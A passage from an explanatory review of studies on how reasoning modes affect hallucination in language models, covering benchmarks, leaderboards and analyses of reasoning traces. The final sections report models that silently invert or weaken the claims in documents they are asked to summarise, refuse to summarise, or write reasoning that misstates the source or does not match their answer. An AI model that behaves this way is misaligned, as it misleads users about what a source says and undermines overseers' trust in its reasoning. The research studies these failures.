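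Models in this trial had 256 tokens for the answer, plus about 16,000 for reasoning if thinking was on. These limits favoured thinking, so they can't explain why the Claude models made more causal errors with it on.

The increase wasn't uniform across the causal questions. In one level, a chain of events opens gates, and the model has to work out from the layout that they stay open. Thinking raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate there from 25.0% to 31.2%. In another, a flood puts out a fire and a notice board gives the wrong times for both. Thinking lowered the model's error rate there from 56.1% to 38.5%, perhaps because it had more opportunity to notice that the board was wrong.

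The results for chess were very different. The models looked at a position or a list of moves and answered questions about captures, threats and legal moves. Thinking cut the error rate from 39.7% to 19.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 33.3% to 24.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 48.3% to 0.3% for GPT-5.5. On questions that required predicting the result of a move, GPT-5.5's error rate fell from 43% to 1%, but Sonnet's fell only from 49% to 44%. The rules of chess are exact, so a model can work out each step instead of guessing it. However, the 256-token limit may account for much of GPT-5.5's gain, because the model had little room to follow a long game when its reasoning setting was off.

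The third test used records of command-line sessions, 30,000 to 60,000 characters long, in which an older model had attempted software tasks. These records are closer to real documents than the material in the other two tests. With medium thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall error rate fell from 20.8% to 17.8%, and its error rate on facts stated in the record fell from 25.7% to 18.1%. GPT-5.5's overall error rate fell from 13.6% to 5.9%. Its error rate on causal questions fell from 6.6% to 0.9%, so thinking doesn't always make causal answers worse. GPT-5.4 wrote the questions and the expected answers, which may have favoured GPT-5.5, a closely related model.

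A news summary mostly restates facts from its source, so the questions about visible facts resemble it most. Thinking improved accuracy on those questions in most comparisons. The short grid-world descriptions left little room for improvement, since the Claude models already answered more than 96% of such questions correctly without thinking. The gain was larger with the long command-line records, where relevant facts are harder to find.

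A model may also read a source more carefully without judging whether it makes sense. *Trust, but Don't Verify* tested whether models would discount claims backed by impossible statistics. On the study's measure of influence, these claims scored within 0.03 of claims backed by valid statistics for every model tested, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B, whether thinking was on or off.

### Correct answers overturned and wrong ones repaired

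Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3 models on the closed-book questions of TriviaQA with thinking on and off and compared the two answers to each question. An answer counts as "repaired" if it was wrong without thinking and right with it, and as "overturned" if the reverse happened. All the figures are percentages of the whole question set:

| Model | Correct without thinking | Correct with thinking | Repaired | Overturned |
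|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 24.7 | 31.6 | 12.3 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 39.8 | 46.1 | 12.2 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.2 | 56.4 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 59.1 | 62.8 | 10.5 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 61.2 | 65.1 | 10.2 | 6.3 |

Thinking helped every model overall, but it also made many correct answers wrong. With thinking, Qwen3 8B corrected 11.7% of its answers and changed 7.5% from right to wrong, for a net gain of 4.2 percentage points. It lost about one in seven of the answers it had got right without thinking. Larger models kept a larger share of their correct answers. The smallest model lost more than a fifth of them, and the largest lost about a tenth.

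When asked which country administers Christmas Island, one of the models correctly answered Australia without reasoning first. When it did reason, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. Wang and colleagues found that the reasoning behind changed answers often contained phrases such as "But wait" or "Hmm, not sure". Longer reasoning can't supply a fact the model lacks, and it can lead the model to abandon a correct answer.

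Thinking did not cause every change, because answers also vary at random. If a model had a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly in either mode, about 25 answers would go from right to wrong and another 25 from wrong to right even if thinking had no effect. The overturned and repaired figures therefore probably overstate the effect of thinking, though the net gain does not have this bias. The judge also counted refusals as wrong, so some "overturned" answers may be cases where the model became more cautious.

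The net gain was smaller on NQ_Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. Qwen3 8B changed 9.4% of its answers from wrong to right and 8.1% from right to wrong, for a net gain of 1.3 points. On the obscure facts in SimpleQA, its accuracy rose only from 4.2% to 5.0%.

It is hard to predict which questions will benefit from thinking. Qwen3 8B's accuracy on TriviaQA would be 63.9% if it always used the mode, with or without thinking, that gave the right answer. Wang and colleagues trained a small classifier to choose the mode from the question, but accuracy was 54.9%, which is worse than always using thinking. Training Qwen3 8B itself further worked better. For each training question, the model produced six answers with thinking and two without, and the training favoured answers that did better than the group's average. This raised accuracy to 58.0%, compared with 56.9% for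 the same kind of training with thinking answers alone.

### Long answers with citations

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) tested longer answers. Models answered questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming in three-turn conversations, and the prompts required a citation for every factual claim. A judge based on GPT-5 mini looked up the cited sources and counted a claim as hallucinated if the source did not exist or did not support it. For programming, the judge checked each answer for software packages and functions that do not exist.

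The table gives hallucination rates, in percent, without and then with thinking. The models had no web search, so they had to recall both the claims and the citations:

| Model | Law | Research papers | Medical guidelines | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.8 → 46.9 | 91.1 → 87.3 | 92.8 → 83.8 | 50.3 → 41.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4 → 33.5 | 79.4 → 75.3 | 72.7 → 74.0 | 36.8 → 32.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.4 → 55.7 | 90.1 → 88.6 | 89.0 → 88.1 | 67.8 → 74.6 |

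Thinking reduced GPT-5's hallucination rate in every field and GPT-5.2's in three of the four. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate hardly changed, except in programming, where it rose. GPT-5.2 improved most on law, possibly because many of the legal questions require applying a rule to a set of facts. Questions about research papers depend more on remembering what a particular paper contains.

Web search helped much more than thinking did on the research questions. Thinking lowered GPT-5.2's hallucination rate by four points, and adding search lowered it by another 23, to 52.6%. Search did not help on the law questions, where the rate rose slightly, from 33.5% to 35.6%.

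These rates depend on a judge that also makes mistakes. In a check of about 120 claims about research papers, it agreed with two human annotators 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. Such errors matter less for a 13-point difference than for a one- or two-point difference.

### Questions a model should decline

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests models on invented terms and names, for which the only correct response is that the model doesn't know. Jung and Gonen recombined parts of real ones to create more than 60,000, such as a supposed conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human", and discarded any that appeared in 2.3 trillion tokens of text. A model hallucinates if it gives information about one of the remaining inventions instead of declining.

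GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, hallucinated less at its medium reasoning level than at its low one on every type of question:

| Question | Terms, low → medium | Names, low → medium |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 4.1% → 2.4% | 4.7% → 3.9% |
| What does it mean? | 54.8% → 41.0% | 61.5% → 57.7% |
| When did it originate or take place? | 55.0% → 30.5% | 56.2% → 38.0% |
| Where did it originate or take place? | 72.7% → 43.9% | 80.4% → 67.5% |

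Jung and Gonen counted only finished answers, and at the medium and high reasoning levels the model often reached its token limit before giving one. If it tended to run out of tokens on questions it would have got wrong, part of the improvement comes from excluding those questions. The model seldom said that an invented thing existed when asked directly, but it often gave a location for one. It mainly had difficulty with questions that assume the thing exists.

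A model can decline to answer a question and still hallucinate. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses in which various models declined to answer, and 11 contained false statements about related subjects.

Other models responded differently to more reasoning. Fan and colleagues also asked short questions about obscure artworks and research papers. With thinking, GPT-5.2 declined to answer more often and the DeepSeek model less often. In the earlier test by Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up reasons for its answer on some questions when it had a larger reasoning budget.

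About 105 of the questions about command-line records in the HalluWorld trial tested whether a model recognizes the limits of the evidence. GPT-5.5 got 80.8% of these right without thinking, 77.9% at the low setting, 76.9% at medium, 84.3% at high and 78.6% at the highest. Liu and colleagues take the dips as a sign that reasoning interferes with admitting uncertainty, but the fall from no thinking to medium is about four questions. It is clearer that thinking didn't solve the problem. At every thinking setting, GPT-5.5 got at least 97% of every other type of question about the records right, compared with at most 84.3% of these.

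Reasoning may make models more willing to commit to an answer in general. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), Qwen3 models that checked existing text for hallucinations found more of them and gave fewer "uncertain" verdicts when thinking was turned on. This willingness helps when a model has the facts it needs, but does harm when the model should decline to answer.

### Larger budgets

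Two of the trials increased the reasoning effort in several steps. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers in the HalluWorld tests and of hallucinated claims in the legal questions from Fan and colleagues:

| Model and task | Off | Low | Medium | High | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, command-line records | 20.8 | 19.7 | 17.8 | 16.1 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.5, command-line records | 13.6 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
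| Claude Sonnet 4.6, grid worlds | 7.2 | 8.1 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.5, grid worlds | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.8 | – |
| GPT-5.2, legal questions | 46.4 | 28.8 | 33.5 | 25.7 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5, legal questions | – | 46.2 | 44.7 | 44.8 | – |

Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the command-line records improved with every increase in reasoning. The short token limit may have worsened its answers without thinking, but that limit did not apply from the low setting to the highest, and its error rate kept falling across those settings. These records are long, and a model that reasons for longer can compare more parts of them.

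GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 made most of their gains at the lowest reasoning setting, and their results moved up and down at higher settings. On the command-line records, GPT-5.5's error rates from the low to the highest setting correspond to between 18 and 31 wrong answers out of about 529, so some of that movement could be chance. GPT-5.2's error rate on legal questions was almost five points higher at medium than at low, which could also be partly chance because several claims come from the same conversation and may repeat the same error.

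Where thinking increased errors, even the low setting did so. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate on causes and consequences in the grid worlds rose from 19.7% without thinking to 25.0% at the low setting, and was 27.1% at the highest. Its error rate on visible facts fell to about 1% at medium and high but rose back to 2.5% at the highest setting, nearly the same as without thinking. GPT-5.5's causal error rate stayed between 24.5% and 25.9% at every setting.

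The number of errors can also grow while the hallucination rate stays constant. Claude Opus 4.5's rate on legal questions barely changed between low and high effort, but the number of different references it cited rose from 734 to 1,073. Fan and colleagues checked at most five claims per answer, so they didn't count all the false claims in long answers. If the number of claims grew in proportion to the number of references, high-effort answers would contain over 40% more hallucinated claims than low-effort ones.

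## Leaderboards and reasoning traces of released models

Tests that change only a model's reasoning setting cover a few models at a time, but public leaderboards compare dozens of released models on the same task. Reasoning models have done badly on some of these leaderboards. Leaderboards score only the finished text, so researchers have also examined reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its answer.

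### How Vectara scores summaries

Vectara sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations and has run a leaderboard for summaries since 2023. The company scores the summaries with its own detection model, HHEM, so it has a commercial interest in the leaderboard's reputation.

Each model receives the same articles and an instruction to summarize them. HHEM compares every summary with its article and scores it from 0 to 1. Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination, and a model's hallucination rate is the percentage of its summaries counted this way. A summary with five false claims therefore counts no more than a summary with one. If a model declines to summarize an article, that article doesn't affect its hallucination rate but lowers a separate "answer rate". A model could improve its position by refusing the hardest articles, and Vectara left models with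 answer rates below 95% out of its main chart.

The original dataset had about 1,000 articles. Bao and colleagues, who took their test passages from it, report that the middle half of the articles by length had between 106 and 380 words. Some passages were intended to mislead models, such as a text that mixed facts about two people with the same profession. Over time, the leading models' scores became too close for the leaderboard to distinguish between them.

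In November 2025, Vectara introduced a new dataset of more than 7,700 articles in fields such as law, medicine, finance and technology. Some are as long as 32,000 tokens, and about half are complex texts, such as a reference manual for an electronic device. The new prompt forbids inference and outside knowledge and limits summaries to 20% of the article's length. Vectara does not publish the articles, which makes it harder for developers to train models on them but also prevents outsiders from checking the scores.

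Hallucination rates were much higher on the new dataset. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%, and models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM had slightly higher rates. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 had rates above 10%. Rates were generally higher for longer and more complex articles. These figures date from the launch and cover models at least a year old. According to DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, the leaderboard had more than 100 models by May 2026.

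### DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3

The best-known result from the older dataset is a comparison from early 2025. In Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*, the reasoning model R1 had a hallucination rate of 14.3%, compared with 3.9% for V3, an earlier model that doesn't reason before it answers. Vectara also had pairs of language models judge the same summaries, following a procedure from Google's FACTS benchmark, and repeated the comparison with two OpenAI models. These are the hallucination rates in percent:

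| Scored by | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 (reasoning) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 14.3 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.37 | 2.99 | 1.00 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.09 | 1.99 | 0.90 | 1.39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.89 | 2.69 | 1.39 | 1.89 |

R1 did worse than V3 by every measure, but the size of the gap depends on the judge. On about 1,000 articles, HHEM flagged roughly 100 more summaries from R1 than from V3, while the model judges flagged only 11 to 14 more. The HHEM gap is far too large to be chance. The model judges' gaps are each about one and a half times their standard error, so they could be chance.

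The results for the OpenAI models are mixed. HHEM detected more hallucinations in o1's summaries than in GPT-4o's, but all three pairs of judges found fewer. The differences range from five to nine summaries. Vectara concluded that it was too early to say whether reasoning makes hallucination worse.

Vectara suggested that R1 writes many borderline summaries. R1's median HHEM score was 0.91, close to V3's 0.93, but its average was lower (0.82 against 0.92) and its scores varied much more. The same pattern would appear if a minority of R1's summaries were clearly wrong. One of the published figures for V3 must also be mistaken. If V3's scores had an average of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.06, as published, at most about 2% of them could fall below 0.5, yet its hallucination rate was 3.9%.

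Another possible explanation is that R1 adds material that is absent from the article but often true, such as "the capital of Portugal" in the Lisbon museum example. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often did this in the tests by Bao and colleagues. HHEM might flag such additions while a more lenient model judge accepts them, which would explain why the gap differs in size. If R1 does the same as Claude, its high rate partly reflects unwanted helpfulness, but people would have to read the summaries to confirm this.

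Neither kind of judge is reliable enough to settle the matter. HHEM-2.1, the version used in the R1 comparison, was only 55% accurate on the difficult summaries in FaithBench. The model judges may have been no better. Bao and colleagues tested a chain-of-thought judging prompt from FACTS and found it less accurate than a simple prompt for all four OpenAI models they tried, with GPT-4o's accuracy falling from 56% to 52%. They suspect that hallucinations in the judges' reasoning led to wrong judgments.

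HHEM is better at ranking models than at judging difficult summaries. The leaderboard's ranking of the ten models in FaithBench has a correlation of about 0.86 with their ranking by human-labelled unwanted hallucinations. None of the ten was a reasoning model, so the agreement may not extend to R1's style of writing.

### A judge with human-labelled examples

Problems with existing detectors led to a second leaderboard, also at Vectara. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) introduced FaithJudge, a language model that judges an output using examples of other models' outputs for the same source, in which people have marked the hallucinations. For instance, if several earlier summaries of the museum story had wrongly blamed a burst pipe, the judge would be given those summaries, with the errors marked, when it checked a new one.

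FaithJudge can use a source only after people have labelled several outputs for it. These labels should help because some sources tend to lead to particular mistakes, but the labelling makes the method hard to extend to thousands of new articles. The leaderboard covers summaries, answers from documents and texts written from data.

The ranking of reasoning models changes with this judge. The table compares rates from the original Vectara leaderboard with those listed in *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025). The figure for o3-mini on the original leaderboard comes from TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did*:

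| Model | HHEM, original dataset | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 15.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% | 9.8% (May 2025 version) |

On the original leaderboard, the hallucination rate of DeepSeek's R1 was nearly ten times GPT-4o's. With FaithJudge, a later version of R1 had a clearly lower rate than GPT-4o. The reversal could be due to the model update or to the leaderboards' different tasks and judges. The lowest rates on the poster are for Gemini 2.5 Flash (6.3%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (6.7%), both of which can reason before they answer.

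### Conflicting results for GPT-5

In Yuan and Zhang's comparison, people rated GPT-5 the most faithful of five systems. HKU Business School's *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, which tested 37 models in Chinese, gave GPT-5 a score of 100 for avoiding what it calls faithful hallucination, meaning departures from the context. On Vectara's newer leaderboard, however, GPT-5's hallucination rate was above 10%, more than three times that of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

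The results can all be right, because they compare GPT-5 with different models. The other four systems that people rated in Yuan and Zhang's study were GPT-4.1 with different prompts. GPT-5 could be more faithful than GPT-4.1 and still less faithful than the best models from Google, Mistral or DeepSeek.

The documents also matter. According to TechRadar, GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 1.4% on Vectara's original dataset, slightly below GPT-4o's 1.49%. GPT-5's rate was therefore at least seven times as high on Vectara's newer test. The new articles are longer and harder, but Vectara also changed the prompt and the detector. Its *Hallucination Leaderboard* used HHEM-2.1 in August 2025, while DEV.co lists HHEM-2.3 for the later version.

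Longer summaries are another likely cause, because a summary with more claims has more chances to include an unsupported one. People in Yuan and Zhang's study rated GPT-5's summaries the most complete and the least concise. If every claim has a 1% chance of being unsupported, a summary with 10 claims contains an error about 10% of the time and one with 20 claims about 18% of the time, even though the error rate per claim is the same. Summaries can still differ in length under Vectara's 20% limit, which allows up to 6,400 tokens for the longest articles.

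A person who rates faithfulness from 1 to 5 can take off a little for a harmless addition. HHEM also gives a graded score, but the leaderboard converts it to pass or fail, so a model that often adds a little background could do well with human raters and badly on the leaderboard.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning. Released models differ in size, training data, writing style and willingness to refuse, and even R1 and V3 differ in more than whether they reason. The results also vary too much to fit a simple rule. Several well-known reasoning models had high hallucination rates on Vectara's newer leaderboard, but on the original one, o3-mini at its high reasoning setting had the lowest rate among OpenAI's models.

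The Hong Kong ranking includes two models with thinking on and off, which comes closer to a test of reasoning. With thinking on, Claude 4 Opus fell from 96 to 92 for sticking to the context but rose from 64 to 73 for factual accuracy. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro fell from 88 to 84 and rose from 57 to 60 on the same measures. However, the top context scores are all multiples of four, which suggests a test of about 25 items, so each drop would come from a single item.

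### Unsupported statements in reasoning

A faithful answer can follow reasoning that misstates the source. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, measured this with two small reasoning models that answered questions about news articles. A larger model, Qwen3 32B, checked every sentence of the reasoning against the article:

| Share with no unsupported content | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | Qwen3 1.7B |
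|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 67.4% | 92.0% |
| Steps that matter most for the answer | 39.1% | 52.9% |
| Whole reasoning trace | 6.0% | 28.4% |

The comparison exaggerates the difference because a trace contains many sentences and fails if any of them lacks support. If a trace had 40 sentences and each were supported 93% of the time, only about 5% of traces would pass. Individual sentences could then be more reliable than the final answers. Some of the unsupported sentences may also be irrelevant to the answer. The middle row partly corrects for both problems because it counts only the steps with the most influence on the answer. These steps were still error-free less often than the answers were.

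Nie and colleagues also tested whether an error in the reasoning matters when the answer is correct. GPT-5.2 wrote new questions about the facts that the small models had misstated in their reasoning. The models gave unfaithful answers to 59% and 49% of these questions, which shows that some of the errors were real misreadings of the article. The percentages are inflated, however, because the researchers kept only the question that produced the most errors out of five for each case.

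Chemistry allows a stricter check, because a program can compare a statement about a molecule with the molecule itself. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, tested four released reasoning models on twelve tasks, such as working out a molecule's structure from a description. They looked for mentions of functional groups, small clusters of atoms that affect how a molecule reacts. They counted a mention as fabricated if the group was absent from the question, the model's answer and the correct answer, if there was one. Even in the most faithful of the four models, about 14% of mentions were fabricated.

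These fabrications were almost unrelated to whether the answer was right. When the model Chem-R worked out structures from descriptions, about 31% of its correct responses and 37% of its wrong ones contained a fabricated group. In one correct response, the reasoning mentioned nitrogen atoms although the molecule has none.

To find out why, Li and colleagues took correct responses and replaced a functional group with a wrong one. This made 5% of Chem-R's answers wrong when the change was in the reasoning and 41% when it was in the question. The model evidently relied on the question and largely ignored its own statements about functional groups. The reasoning still had some effect, because replacing the whole trace with one from another problem changed about 30% of the correct answers. Chem-R also writes fragments of the structure in chemical notation as it reasons, and errors in those fragments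 made more answers wrong than errors in the names of groups.

The chemistry results don't show how often a summary would still be correct if the model's notes contained an error, since a summary may depend more on the wording of the notes than a chemistry answer does.

Rewarding only correct answers doesn't make the reasoning more reliable. The base model behind Chem-R fabricated 34.7% of its claims. Training on worked chemistry examples reduced this to 22.1%, and a further stage that rewarded correct answers left it at 22.6%. When Li and colleagues rewarded a correct answer only if the reasoning contained no fabricated groups, the rate fell to 4.3% without reducing performance. The reasoning stayed about as long as before, so a model can reason at length without fabricating more.

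Nie and colleagues reached a similar result with articles, using HHEM to reward or penalize each sentence of the reasoning. The DeepSeek model's share of faithful answers across five question sets rose from 66% to 80%, and its score for agreement with the correct answers rose from 45 to 62. Both methods change the model's training, and neither study shows that a prompt can have the same effect.

### Reasoning that disagrees with the summary

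A model may also read its source correctly and still report something else. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested this with documents that present a claim as the conclusion of a large study. Each of their 940 cases has two versions of the same document, one with a claim that models tend to believe and one with a claim that they tend to reject. For example, one version concludes that infants should sleep on their backs, and the other that they should sleep on their stomachs. The model has to summarize the document in one sentence, whether or not the claim is true. The cases fall into ten categories:

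| Group | Categories | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | health misinformation, scientific misinformation and two kinds of social bias | 386 |
| Knowledge | false facts, mathematics and harder mathematics | 248 |
| Disputed questions | history and morals, politics and open scientific questions | 306 |

A summary counts as faithful if it reports the claim unchanged, even if a separate note warns that the claim may be wrong. Failures include weakening the claim, adding a correction, calling the document satire and refusing to summarize it. The most misleading failure is silent inversion, in which the summary states the opposite of the document with no sign of the change. This counts as a hallucination even when the new statement is true.

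With a direct prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote faithful summaries for 99% of the documents with claims it accepted and 67% of those with claims it rejected. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning first, those rates fell to 42% and 10%. Claude often described the documents as parodies or thought experiments. Llama 3.1 70B's rate for claims it rejected also fell, from 70% to 54%.

Zahraei and colleagues had another model, Qwen2.5 32B, classify the reasoning that came before summaries of rejected claims. These are the results when the prompt also included the line "You are a helpful assistant":

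| Type of reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral account of the document | 17.6% | 74.3% | 81.3% |
| Open announcement of a correction | 11.8% | 6.6% | 3.7% |
| No mention of the change | 3.2% | 13.4% | 7.8% |
| Argument that the document is untrustworthy | 65.1% | 1.5% | 5.3% |
| Decision that the document is fiction or satire | 0.7% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| Independent solution in place of the document's | 1.4% | 3.9% | 0.1% |
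| Commitment to report the claim, then a summary that changes it | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The last row shows the clearest kind of disagreement between reasoning and summary, which hardly ever occurred. The paper's text gives a maximum of 0.1% for every model, but its detailed results show 0.4% for DeepSeek-V3 without the "helpful assistant" line, or about four of the 940 cases.

The judging instructions probably made this number too low. Under them, the judge had to classify the reasoning without considering whether the summary was faithful, although the last type depends on that. The results for DeepSeek-V3 suggest that the judge put some mismatches in the first row. It classified the reasoning as neutral in 81.3% of cases, but only 71.6% of the summaries were faithful, so at least 91 unfaithful summaries followed reasoning that the judge considered neutral. These are not necessarily cases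 of the last type, because a neutral account is not a promise to report the claim. Still, in about one case in ten, reasoning can look sound and lead to an unfaithful summary. People checked a sample of the judge's labels for summaries and agreed with nearly all of them, but they did not check its labels for reasoning.

The documents are artificial, and reasoning had a different effect on real ones. Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models 328 social media posts containing health misinformation. Depending on the model, 37% to 46% of summaries were unfaithful with a direct prompt, and 17% to 42% with chain of thought. Silent inversion almost disappeared, and most failures only weakened the claim. The posts had no matching versions with true claims, so the test can't show how much of the unfaithfulness came from the models disagreeing with the posts.

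Telling models to report only what the document states, without adding knowledge or judgment, made most of them more faithful but made five of the 15 less faithful. Without this instruction, Gemma 3 12B often reported a claim accurately and added a separate warning. The instruction ruled out such warnings, and the model's faithfulness on social bias fell by 26 percentage points.

The largest changes came from training. Tülu 3 70B is an open model with released versions from several stages of its training. After it was trained on example answers, 91% of its summaries of the safety documents were faithful. After the next stage, which trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, 36% were faithful and 47% silently inverted the claim.
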